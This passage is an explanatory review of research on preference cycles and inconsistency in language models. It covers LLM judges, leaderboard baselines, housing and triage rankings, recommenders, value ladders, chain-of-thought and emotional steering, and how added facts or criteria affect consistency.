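Xu and colleagues tried six prompts to make GPT-4-Turbo's judgments more transitive, using the three closely matched models. Some prompts required a short explanation before the verdict, a simple form of chain-of-thought. Some included a checklist of yes-or-no questions that GPT-4-Turbo had written for each instruction, and some allowed the judge to declare a tie.

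| Prompt | Instructions free of order effects | Violations, tie band | Violations, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict only, checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Explanation first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Explanation first, checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Explanation first, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Explanation first, checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

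The checklist alone barely helped, removing four violations when near-ties counted and none when they didn't. Xu and colleagues suggest that the automatically written checklists were too coarse to separate similar answers.

Asking for an explanation reduced position bias but doubled the number of violations. Xu and colleagues think that writing out reasons leads the judge to apply its own criteria, which may conflict with the checklist. Their scoring method may also have contributed. After an explanation, a model usually gives nearly all the probability to one verdict, so each of the four answers is effectively a whole vote. If the answers split two to two, the average is close to 50%, which counts as a tie, and most violations involve ties.

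The last two rows aren't comparable with the others, because ties the judge declares still count as ties without the tie band. All six prompts were also tested with the same judge and the same three models, so the result is weak evidence of what chain-of-thought does in general. Experiments that turn chain-of-thought on and off in other judges are a better test.

### The choice of baseline

AlpacaEval's leaderboard depends heavily on which model is the baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model as the baseline once. Only four models kept the same position throughout, and pairs of rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average.

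They attribute this to intransitive verdicts, yet they found no cycle in the overall win rates. A cycle appeared only when they used a single answer per comparison, in random order. In that cycle, Qwen 1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen. The three models scored within about three percentage points of one another on AlpacaEval.

A leaderboard can change with the baseline even if the judge is transitive on every instruction. For example, a judge might rank four models' answers, from best to worst, as A, X, B, Y on half the instructions and X, B, Y, A on the other half. Against baseline X, A wins half the time and B never wins, so A ranks higher. Against baseline Y, A still wins half the time but B always wins, so B ranks higher. Some of the instability in leaderboards may therefore come from models being good at different things.

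Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every pair of models and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into scores. They checked the resulting ranking against Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With a correction for the judge's preference for longer answers, the Spearman rank correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, and Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings, from 82.1% to 86.3%.

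The second figure means that AlpacaEval disagreed with the human ranking on 17 of the 190 pairs of models, and the tournament disagreed with it on 13. Correcting for length made a bigger difference, reducing AlpacaEval's disagreements from 35 to 17.

The tournament makes the ranking more stable without making the judge more transitive. Bradley–Terry scores can't express a cycle, so the scoring spreads each contradiction over many comparisons, and no single opponent decides a model's rank. (Filtering intransitive verdicts out of a judge's training data would instead change the judge itself.)

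In a full tournament, adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes 19 sets of comparisons instead of one. Xu and colleagues reduce this to five by matching the new model first against a random opponent and then against the models with the closest scores. The resulting rankings agree with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from the full tournament.

### Ranking people for housing and emergency care

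Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, asked models to set priorities among people. One task used records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who had sought housing help in St. Louis. The model had to say which of two households was more likely to need homeless services again within two years, even if it received help now. In the other task, the model had to say whom staff should see first, using the records of 500 emergency patients at a Boston hospital.

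The records were sensitive, so the researchers ran three small open models on their own hardware. The models could declare a tie and gave a short reason for each decision. Sometimes the reason supported the opposite choice, so a second model had to work out the final decision.

The researchers measured cycles with the coefficient of consistency,

ζ = 1 − T/T(max),

where T is the number of cyclic triads and T(max) is the largest number possible. In a large group, the share of cyclic triads is close to (1 − ζ)/4, so a ζ of 0.84 means that about 4% of triads are cyclic. They had the models compare only 40% of the pairs and estimated ζ from the triads with all three comparisons. They then repeated the process with a fresh sample of pairs and measured how well the two rankings agreed, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings.

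| Group | Cyclic triads: DeepSeek-R1 8B | Cyclic triads: Llama 3 8B | Cyclic triads: Qwen 2.5 7B | Agreement: DeepSeek-R1 8B | Agreement: Llama 3 8B | Agreement: Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 3.7% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 0.887 | 0.923 | 0.925 |
| Families | 4.6% | 3.4% | 5.2% | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.930 |
| Emergency patients | 4.0% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.897 |

All of these rates are far below the 25% expected from coin flips. Qwen had the most cycles in all three groups but also the most repeatable rankings. Pokharel and colleagues take this as evidence that transitivity and repeatability are separate qualities. They must be separate in principle, because a program that shuffled the households and then answered every question from the shuffled list would have no cycles but would give a different ranking each time. The evidence from the models is weaker, because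 each agreement figure compares only two runs and the three figures for emergency patients are nearly identical.

More comparisons can stabilise a ranking even if the share of cycles stays the same. In simulations with ζ at 0.5, agreement between runs rose from about 0.55 with 20 items to 0.79 with 100, because each item took part in more comparisons. Pokharel and colleagues therefore recommend first having the model compare every pair in a sample of about 30 cases to measure ζ. If ζ is low, the judgements themselves are the problem, but if it is high and the rankings still vary, collecting more comparisons should help.

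### Splitting comparisons into a ranking and a remainder

Counting cyclic triads ignores how strong each preference is. Pokharel and colleagues describe an alternative, the Hodge decomposition, which splits a set of comparisons into a part that a single set of scores can explain and a cyclic part, but they use the simpler ζ in their own analysis.

Suppose a judge prefers A to B by 3 points, B to C by 2 and A to C by 2. If these margins were differences between fixed scores, A would beat C by 5. Going round the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, where consistent scores would give 0. The method divides this 3 equally among the three steps, so the cyclic part is 1 point on each. Removing it leaves A over B by 2, B over C by 1 and A over C by 3, which fits scores of 3, 1 and 0. If some pairs are missing, there may also be a third part, the inconsistencies around longer loops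 that can't be traced to any single triad.

This example has a cyclic part but no preference cycle, because A beats both B and C, and B beats C. The decomposition therefore detects the same kind of inconsistency as the soft measure of Xu and colleagues.

### Recommending from a list

Recommenders usually choose from a list, so good results on pairs may not carry over to lists. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay tested four small open models on film recommendations built from MovieLens-100K, a collection of viewers' ratings.

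| Rule | What it requires | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C | 5–13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding C to the list doesn't change the order of A and B | 30–59% |
| Sen's α | An item chosen from a long list is still chosen from a shorter list that contains it | 37–65% |
| Sen's β | If two items are both chosen from a short list, a longer list can't make only one of them a choice | 4–6% |

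Upadhyay concludes that models handle pairs much better than lists. The percentages exaggerate the contrast, because random answers would violate transitivity less often than Sen's α. Coin flips violate transitivity 25% of the time. A model that picked a film at random from a list, then picked at random between that film and another from the list, would violate Sen's α 50% of the time. If the second pick were from five films instead of two, the rate would be 80%.

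Even so, a recommender that rarely produces cycles can be unreliable. If adding a film that nobody wants changes which of two others the model recommends, whoever compiles the list can influence the result without creating a cycle.

### Which cycles are costly

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are common in any system of pairwise votes when the options are nearly equal. If three answers are about equally good, it matters little which is ranked first. A cycle among clearly different options is more serious, because any ranking must place some option above one the judge strongly prefers to it.

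The weakest preference in the cycle helps distinguish these cases. If a judge prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90%, and C to A 55%, ranking them A-B-C contradicts only a slight preference. If the judge also prefers C to A 90% of the time, every ranking contradicts a strong preference. Xu and colleagues have the probabilities needed for this check but report only counts and averages.

The results suggest that most of GPT-4-Turbo's preference cycles occur among answers of nearly equal quality, since cycles were about 11 times as common among closely matched models as among those far apart. This evidence is indirect, because two models with the same average win rate can give answers of very different quality to a particular instruction.

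It is unclear which kind of cycle dominates in the housing and hospital rankings. Pokharel and colleagues found that as the group grew, the share of cyclic triads stayed about the same. In a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores, that share would fall towards zero, because most triads would contain large gaps in score. They conclude that the models' errors do not depend on how far apart two cases are in the ranking.

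But they varied group size by drawing random subsets of the same cases, and for any judge, a random subset has on average the same share of cyclic triads as the full group. The result is therefore compatible with a judge that errs mainly on similar households.

*TrustJudge* (2025) counts a contradiction when a judge, scoring answers separately, gives one a higher score than another but doesn't prefer it in a direct comparison. This resembles the mismatch between prices and choices in the gamble experiments. Scores can also help explain a cycle. If the answers all scored 4 out of 5, they are probably nearly tied, but a near-tie is an unlikely explanation if they scored 5, 3 and 1.

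Intransitive verdicts may arise because the judge applies different criteria to different pairs. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) reports that they also occur in searches that need reasoning, where a document can be relevant in several valid ways. Such documents may differ greatly and still have no obvious order.

A cycle can matter to the people in it even when their claims are nearly equal. If two households have an equal claim to the last home, either choice may be defensible, but one household goes without. Pokharel and colleagues object that a household's rank may then depend on how the software happens to resolve contradictions, and that this is worse when one system makes the decisions for everyone. A cycle among such households would be a reason to hold a lottery or ask a caseworker, since a model may favour whichever household comes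 first in the prompt.

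## Comparisons with and without chain-of-thought

Experimenters can test whether chain-of-thought removes preference cycles by asking a model the same questions with and without reasoning. Some tell an ordinary chat model to write a short explanation before its answer. Others use a model trained to reason at length and switch that mode on and off. Short explanations slightly increased cycles in two language models acting as judges. Trained reasoning made most models' preferences more consistent. The improvement was large in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family but small or absent in three models from other developers.

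### Judges that explain before deciding

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B as judges to compare pairs of answers from MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part conversations and six models' answers to each part. Depending on the condition, the judge either gave only its verdict or first wrote a short comparison of the two answers.

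The researchers presented every pair in both orders and combined the two results in two ways. The first method counted each order as one vote, which gave a tie when the orders disagreed. The second averaged the probabilities from the two orders.

A triad counts as intransitive if A beats B, and B beats or ties C, but A doesn't beat C. Many of these triads contain a tie when votes decide each comparison, but exact ties are rare with averaged probabilities, so nearly all the intransitive triads found that way are real cycles.

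| Judge and method | Intransitive triads: verdict only | Intransitive triads: explanation first | Accuracy: verdict only | Accuracy: explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, votes | 2.2% | 2.6% | 85.6% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o, averages | 0.3% | 0.7% | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, votes | 21.8% | 23.4% | 63.0% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, averages | 2.3% | 4.0% | 76.5% | 80.0% |

Accuracy is agreement with human judges on pairs where the judges were unanimous, with half credit for a tie. Explanations raised both accuracy and intransitivity in all four rows.

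The increases in intransitivity are small, and the researchers report no significance test for them. Six answers to each of 160 prompts form at most 3,200 triads, so GPT-4o's averaged figures correspond to an increase from about 10 cycles to 22. Triads that share answers aren't independent, so this difference could well be due to chance. Llama's increase, from about 74 cycles to 128, is less likely to be.

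Other choices in the set-up matter more than whether the model explains its verdicts. On Nectar, a different collection of prompts and answers, GPT-4o produced intransitive triads 2.0% of the time when it gave verdicts on a five-point scale without explaining them, more than six times its rate on MT-Bench.

The experiment also used one prompt per condition and one explanation per comparison, so it doesn't show what would happen if a judge wrote many explanations and the researchers pooled the verdicts. Still, its result is in the same direction as that of Xu and colleagues, who tried six prompts and found that asking for an explanation doubled the violations.

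### How accuracy and cycles can rise together

If a judge's errors were independent, the share of cyclic triads would be p(1 − p), where p is the judge's accuracy, so better accuracy would mean fewer cycles. At GPT-4o's accuracy of 87.3%, the formula gives about 11%, but the observed share was 0.7%. Most of GPT-4o's errors must therefore fit some consistent ranking that the human judges didn't share.

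A judge that starts from a consistent but wrong ranking can become more accurate and less transitive at the same time. Suppose the correct ranking of three answers, from best to worst, is A-B-C, but C is the longest and A the shortest, and the judge prefers longer answers. It ranks them C-B-A, which gets all three comparisons wrong but contains no cycle. Now suppose an explanation leads the judge to correct only its comparison of A and C, where the difference in quality is largest. It then picks A over C, C over B and B over A. One of the three comparisons is now right, but the verdicts form a cycle. If the judge also corrects its comparison of A and B, the verdicts fit the ranking A-C-B and the cycle disappears.

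Of the three pairs, the one furthest apart is probably the easiest to correct, and it is the only one whose correction alone produces a cycle. So a weak judge could temporarily produce more cycles as it improves. This explanation fits Llama better than GPT-4o, since Llama had more room to improve. Wang, Zhang and Choi did not examine individual triads, so it remains untested.

The two measures also cover different comparisons. Accuracy counts only the pairs on which people agreed (1,132 of the 1,814 with human judgements), while the search for cycles includes close pairs. An explanation could improve accuracy on clear pairs and still make choices between close pairs less consistent.

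Explanations may add cycles in a third way, by making the judge more decisive. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdicts fell from 0.114 to 0.012 when it explained itself first. The final probabilities then reflect only the line of argument in the explanation. Suppose the judge would pick A 70% of the time when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, which averages to a modest 55% preference for A. If an explanation pushes these figures to 99.9% and 0.2%, the average is 50.05%, and a tiny, irrelevant change in either figure could reverse the preference.

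With explanations, the average difference between GPT-4o's verdicts in the two orders, a measure of its position bias, fell from 0.132 to 0.108, but the average squared difference rose from 0.056 to 0.100. Because these last two averages are nearly equal, almost every difference must be close to 0 or 1. GPT-4o must therefore have reversed its verdict almost completely on about a tenth of the pairs and hardly changed it on the rest. When the two verdicts on a reversed pair are averaged, they nearly cancel, and the small remainder decides which answer wins. This could produce a few extra cycles even if the judge's criteria haven't changed.

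### Scoring each answer separately

Wang, Zhang and Choi also had the judges score each answer from 1 to 9 without seeing the others. If the average score decides the winner, cycles are impossible with or without an explanation, because each answer keeps the same score against every opponent.

A judge's score for an answer is a probability distribution over the nine options, and some ways of comparing two distributions allow cycles. One is to calculate how often a score drawn for A would exceed a score drawn for B, which is the rule under which Efron's dice form a cycle. Such cycles were very rare for these judges. GPT-4o's scores formed intransitive triads 0.2% of the time without explanations and 0.6% with them, while Llama's did so 0.0% and 0.1% of the time.

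GPT-4o was less accurate on MT-Bench when it scored answers separately. Its best accuracy using average scores was 83.6%, against 87.3% when it chose between two answers. For Llama, the weaker judge, separate scores were both free of cycles and slightly more accurate, at 81.5% without an explanation against 80.0% when it explained and then chose. Adding an explanation to the scoring lowered Llama's accuracy to 78.7%.

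### Improving an option by degrees

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) looked for cycles by improving one option a little at a time. Suppose a model prefers A to B, and prefers A+, a better version of A, to A. If it also prefers B to A+, its preferences form a cycle. A test with a fixed list of unrelated outcomes might not include A+, and so would miss the cycle.

The researchers took outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, with the original in the middle. *Incoherent Values?*, a slide presentation from their lab, MINT, shows a ladder built around a human who is happy for ten minutes. The lowest version is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is a happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

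Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions, and people revised 35 of the ladders. GPT-5.5 then audited 146 candidate ladders. A ladder passed if GPT-5.5 put all seven versions in the intended order and picked the better one in at least 95% of direct comparisons, and 100 ladders passed. A further check looked for steps that changed something besides the intended property. It was lenient, because ladders with inconclusive results stayed eligible. Of the 146 ladders, nine clearly passed this check and 115 were inconclusive.

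Each model compared all seven versions of every outcome with 30 fixed statements on other topics. It made each comparison 20 times, half in each order. This gives 3,000 curves per model. A curve shows how often the model preferred each version of one outcome to one fixed statement. The main score is the share of curves that never fall as the outcome improves.

The test is closely related to the triangle inequality. Let X be the fixed statement, and let A4 and A5 be neighbouring versions, with A5 the better one. If the model's choices come from a mixture of orderings, then

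P(A5 over A4) + P(A4 over X) + P(X over A5) ≤ 2.

If the model always picks A5 over A4, the first term is 1, and the inequality reduces to P(A5 over X) ≥ P(A4 over X). A falling curve therefore breaks the mixture limit, so switching between several consistent rankings can't explain it. (The majority choices themselves form a cycle only if the curve drops from above 50% to below it.)

When models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one in 97.3% of cases on average. The error rate could be higher for neighbouring versions. If all the errors fell on the six neighbouring pairs out of 21, a model would get more than 9% of those pairs wrong, which would allow small drops within the mixture limit.

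MINT gives an example in which GLM-4.5, an open-weight model from Z.ai, chooses between a human's happiness and saving one alligator from death. The model was less likely to choose the fourth version of the happiness option than the third, and less likely to choose the seventh than the sixth. The fourth version is the short original sentence, while the third and fifth describe the feeling at length, so the wording may have contributed to the first drop. That drop would still be an inconsistency if the model prefers the fourth version to the third when it sees them side by side.

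### Reasoning switched off and on

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both ways. The trend columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Curves that never fall: off | Curves that never fall: on | Upward trend: off | Upward trend: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
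| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the main score by 17 to 33 percentage points. The smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it, so greater size can't explain the gain. But the other three models didn't show a similar gain. Their scores changed by +4, +2 and −9 points, an average fall of about one point. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the GPT-5.4 family is overrepresented and that other families may respond differently.

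Even with reasoning, GPT-5.4 often contradicts its own direct choices. In direct comparisons, it chose the better version in every pair on 85 of the 100 ladders. About 1,240 of its 3,000 curves drop at some point, and at most 450 of those can belong to the other 15 ladders. So at least 31% of the 2,550 curves for the 85 ladders drop. Without reasoning, the same calculation gives at least 41%. Some of these drops may be as small as one answer in 20, and each pair was compared directly only once in each order.

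The trend measure fell in all six models, including those whose main score rose, probably because of flat curves. A model that always prefers saving a species to giving someone ten minutes of happiness, however intense, produces a curve that stays at zero. This curve passes the main test because it never falls, but it has no upward trend. Opus 4.6, whose average curve is nearly flat, has the highest main score with reasoning and the lowest trend score.

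A flat curve may reflect a coherent preference, but it reveals little about whether the model responds to improvements. The main test also favours decisive models. A model that was indifferent at every step and answered at random would have well under a 1% chance of producing a curve that never falls. Some of the gain from reasoning could therefore come from the model choosing more firmly between an outcome and the fixed statement, without any better sense of how the seven versions compare. Ajayi and colleagues define a count of statistically significant drops that would help separate these explanations, but their results tables don't include it.

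They also tested whether an outcome's position on its ladder helps predict held-out choices. Reasoning raised the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, in all six models. Part of that score comes from knowing which fixed statement the outcome was compared with, and they measured that part by shuffling the ladder positions. The rest, which comes from ladder position, rose with reasoning in four models and fell in two, GPT-5.4 Mini (0.258 to 0.249) and Nemotron (0.365 to 0.297). This is weaker evidence that reasoning helps than the raw scores suggest, especially as Mini has one of the largest gains on the main test.

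Some of the change may come from the prompt, because the model was instructed to reply with only a letter when reasoning was off and to take its time before answering when it was on. With reasoning on, output was limited to 150 or 200 tokens for the GPT-5.4 models and 3,000 for the other three. The models with the higher limit gained the least consistency, so more reasoning doesn't necessarily make models more consistent.

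### Large gains on some topics, small ones on others

Reasoning helped much more on some topics than on others. GPT-5.4 Mini's score rose from 58% to 86% on global politics, but only from 29% to 36% on personal freedom. The full GPT-5.4's score rose from 56% to 90% on life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion.

Ajayi and colleagues infer that reasoning brings out structure the model already has but can't create it where it is missing. They suggest that models are least coherent on topics where people disagree, because training text contains the disagreement.

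The small categories provide only weak evidence for this argument. Religion has a single ladder, so GPT-5.4's rise from 7% to 10% is a change from two to three curves out of 30. Personal freedom has three ladders, and life and species has four. One poorly designed step in a ladder could make a whole topic look resistant to reasoning.

The comparison between models also points the other way, since GPT-5.4 Nano was the least coherent of the six models without reasoning and gained the most from it. Nano may contain a usable ranking that it can't apply in a single step. That would reconcile the two patterns, but then its low score without reasoning wouldn't show that the ranking is missing. The same may be true of the low scores on religion.

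### Four axioms and emotional steering

*Sparks of Rationality* tests reasoning against the four axioms of expected-utility theory: transitivity, completeness, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is as good to them as B. Independence requires that if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in place of A.

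Models with reasoning switched on satisfied the axioms more often than models without it, across several model families and sizes. The experimenters conclude that models without reasoning are a poor basis for economic or game-theoretic studies, because they often fail even these basic axioms. They report the share of decisions that satisfy the axioms as a group, so an improvement could come from, for example, fewer breaches of independence. The result is therefore only indirect evidence that reasoning removes cycles.

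Reasoning also made models more responsive to emotional steering. The experimenters either told the model to act as if it felt an emotion such as fear, or added a pattern associated with that emotion to its internal activations. Both methods slightly lowered compliance with the axioms, and stronger steering lowered it more.

The effect on the models' choices could be much larger. Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, normally accepted a gamble when its expected value exceeded the sure amount. It almost never gambled when told to be afraid, and it gambled more when told to be angry, even when the expected value was lower than the sure amount. Without reasoning, steering mostly changed a model's tone and had little effect on its decisions in many of the tasks.

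A model that refuses every gamble because the prompt is frightening can still have transitive preferences. Cycles become possible when the prompt's emotional tone varies between questions. If the tone is alarming when the model compares A with B but neutral when it compares B with C, the model may apply a different ranking each time, and choices drawn from different rankings can form a cycle even if each ranking is consistent. Models that use chain-of-thought seem more susceptible to this, because they can treat the tone as a reason for their choice.

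For example, Qwen3 8B was given a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. Without steering, the model calculated that a day's interest at a realistic rate would be five cents, which makes $105 the better offer. It then reconsidered at length and answered that it was indifferent. When the prompt told it to feel fear, it reasoned that a frightened person would want the money immediately and chose the $100.

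Reasoning did not remove other inconsistencies. Qwen3 4B would accept less money to sell an object than it would pay to buy the same object, the reverse of the usual human pattern, and other reasoning models showed similar results. An agent that acted on such prices would lose money every time it sold the object and bought it back.

### How reasoning could remove a cycle or create one

Reasoning removes cycles if it leads the model to give each option a score that doesn't depend on the alternative. For a gamble, that score could be its expected value.

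Reasoning can create cycles if the model bases each choice on the most striking difference between the two options. Suppose a judge compares three essays that would score as follows.

| Essay | Accuracy | Clarity | Depth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 9 | 15 |

The judge picks A over B because the largest gap between them is in accuracy, B over C because the largest gap is in clarity, and C over A because the largest gap is in depth. Each explanation would sound reasonable, yet the verdicts form a cycle. Adding up the three scores for each would put A first and break the cycle.

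A model that judges essays without chain-of-thought may avoid this kind of cycle only because it relies on a poor criterion, such as length. Weighing accuracy, clarity and depth instead would make its judgments better informed but give it more ways to form inconsistent preferences.

The evidence for a common score is strongest for gambles. Qwen3 4B followed expected value closely, as it would if it computed such a score. The preregistered experiment on choices and prices, which included newer models such as GPT-5.5, also suggests a common score. Higher reasoning settings reduced the mismatch between choices and prices but didn't bring them onto one scale.

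For values and outcomes, the gains in the GPT-5.4 family are compatible with either a common score or firmer choices that leave more curves flat. GLM-4.5's decline would follow if reasoning gave each pair its own decisive reason, but it could equally come from the change of prompt. GLM-4.5 also became slightly less accurate at directly comparing versions of the same outcome.

There is only limited evidence that pair-by-pair reasons cause cycles in judges' preferences. Explanations increased cycles by less than two percentage points, and the loss of small differences in probability could account for some of that. In an experiment with longer lists, GPT-4o matched human preferences on MT-Bench 86.8% of the time when it ranked all six answers directly, but 83.7% of the time when it had to write down every pairwise verdict first. This is a further hint that working through pairs can make judgments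 worse, though those verdicts were choices without explanations.

None of these experiments separates the effect of prompted explanations from that of trained reasoning. The judges were models from 2024 that compared texts, while the models with a reasoning mode were mostly from 2026 and chose between gambles or states of the world. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving one recent model both kinds of task with no reasoning, with a short explanation and with its full reasoning mode. Reading the explanations for the choices in each remaining cycle would show whether the model had cited a different criterion for each pair.

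## Adding knowledge to the prompt

No published experiment seems to have measured how adding facts about the options to a model's prompt changes the number of preference cycles. Researchers have tested other kinds of information and other kinds of consistency, but their results can't show how many cycles adding facts would remove.

A prompt can supply four kinds of knowledge, and each might remove cycles with a different cause.

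| Added knowledge | Cycles it could remove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the options | Those that come from ignorance or factual mistakes | How to weigh the facts |
| An explicit criterion | Those that come from applying different standards to different pairs | Whether the criterion is the right one |
| The rule of transitivity | Few by itself, because a model that sees one pair can't tell whether its answer completes a cycle | Which answer to change |
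| The model's own earlier answers | All of them, if the model also follows the rule of transitivity | Whether the earlier answers were right |

### Facts about the options

Adding facts should help most when the question has a correct answer, as with the city populations that Chawla and colleagues used. With both populations in the prompt, a model would only have to compare two numbers. If this cut the model's error rate from 10% to 1% and errors were independent, the average share of cyclic triads would fall from 9% to about 1%.

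In several experiments, though, the prompt already contained the relevant facts and the answers were still inconsistent. Song and colleagues stated every prize and every chance of winning in their gamble questions. Pokharel and colleagues gave models the vital signs, main complaint and medication history of emergency patients, and repeatedly revised their prompts to make the answers more consistent. Both studies still found some cyclic triads. Ford and colleagues described the items and the person's tastes in their prompts, but the models' prices were still inconsistent. None of these experiments had a version without the facts, so the facts may have prevented other inconsistencies.

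Adding facts to the prompt may not be enough to remove intransitive preferences. Suppose a model compares three flats, each scored from 1 to 3 on three attributes, where 3 is best.

| Flat | Price | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a model is given the scores of three flats on price, size and location, and always picks the flat that is better on more attributes. A beats B on price and size, B beats C on price and location, and C beats A on size and location. The model's preferences form a cycle, although it has made no factual mistake and, unlike a judge that finds a different reason for each pair, has applied the same rule throughout. The extra facts cause the cycle in this case, because a model given only the prices would rank the flats A, then B, then C.

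Adding up the scores removes the cycle but leaves a three-way tie, since each flat gets 6 points. Unequal weights usually produce a ranking. If price counts for 50%, size for 30% and location for 20%, A scores 2.3, B 1.9 and C 1.8. If price and location swap weights, A scores 1.7, B 2.2 and C 2.1, so B comes first and A last. The right weights depend on who is going to live there, so no further fact about the flats can decide between these rankings.

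### When a fact changes the model's standard

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models clinical evidence about patients and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate session, each model estimated the probability that the patient was ill. The experimenters then worked out which costs would best explain the decisions. If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs are:

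- diagnose: (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive
- rule out: p × the cost of a false negative
- defer: the cost of deferring.

Suppose a false positive has a loss of 1, a false negative a loss of 4 and deferring a loss of 0.5. When the probability of illness, p, is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 for diagnosing the illness, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so a consistent model defers. At p = 0.6, the expected losses are 0.4, 2.4 and 0.5, so it diagnoses the illness.

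The table shows how often each model chose the option with the lowest loss under the loss function that best fitted its behaviour. This measures whether one standard can explain the decisions, but it doesn't test transitivity.

| Model | Nothing added | True probability added | Model's own estimate added | Costs stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 89.8% | 86.9% | 77.4% |
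| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 77.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 98.8% | 94.5% | 73.7% |

Adding the true probability to the prompt raised consistency by about 22 percentage points on average, and adding the model's own estimate raised it by about 19. That estimate contains no new fact about the patient, so most of the gain must come from having a number in the prompt, whether or not it is right. Part of the gain may also come from better measurement, because the experimenters know which probability the model saw and don't have to rely on an estimate from another session.

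An experiment on whether added facts remove cycles would need a similar control, such as a table of the model's own guesses at half-lives. If that table removed as many cycles as a table of measured half-lives, the cause would be having fixed numbers in the prompt, not the added knowledge.

The probabilities also changed the costs that the decisions implied. Some models deferred almost every time without the probabilities, but when given them, the models acted as if deferring had a higher cost. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much the true probabilities would improve each model's decisions. Predictions that assumed the model's costs stayed the same had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements, while predictions that used the new costs had a correlation of 0.75. A developer who adds facts to some comparisons but not others may therefore get answers based on two different standards,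 which could itself create a cycle.

Extra facts can also make judgements less accurate. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, showed models a chart of 40 past values of a random series and asked for forecasts. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made fairly accurate short-term forecasts when the prompt said only that the process was stable and random. When the prompt also described the type of formula behind the series, the models overestimated how strongly each value depends on the one before. People make this mistake too, but in an earlier experiment the added description made no difference to them.

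### Stating a criterion

A criterion specifies how the model should use the facts. If the prompt gives weights for price, size and location, and the model does the sums correctly, its preferences can't form a cycle.

Housing services have used criteria of this kind for years. One questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, gives every household a total score, so a ranking based on it contains no cycles. But it has fallen out of favour, and Pokharel and colleagues cite evidence that such instruments can be racially biased and predict outcomes poorly. They also describe a conflict over what the criterion should be. Policies often give priority to the most vulnerable households, but caseworkers are judged on results that favour the households that would benefit most. A scoring rule can make the rankings consistent and still resolve this conflict badly.

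Models also follow stated criteria only partly. When Yamin and colleagues specified the costs in the prompt, the costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved towards the specified values, but often fell short of or overshot them. The implied costs moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Asking a model for its own criterion is no substitute, because the costs that models reported matched only 24% to 60% of their decisions.

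Bini and colleagues tried a more general criterion. They gave 12 models, released between 2022 and 2024, six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, none of which tests transitivity. In one question, a person who has received $1,000 chooses between another $500 and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In another, a person who has received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both, the person ends up with either a certain $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro nevertheless took the safe option in the first question and the gamble in the second in all 100 trials, as most people do.

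One added sentence told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. It raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points on preferences and 3 on beliefs. A model that always maximised the same expected utility would have transitive preferences, but the experiment can't show whether the instruction removes preference cycles.

A longer prompt added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility. On three questions about gains and losses, the share of rational answers was about 10 points lower with this prompt than with the single sentence, although the difference was not statistically significant. The answer format may have contributed, because in Bini and colleagues' example the model has to state its choice before its explanation, so it would do the calculation only after deciding.

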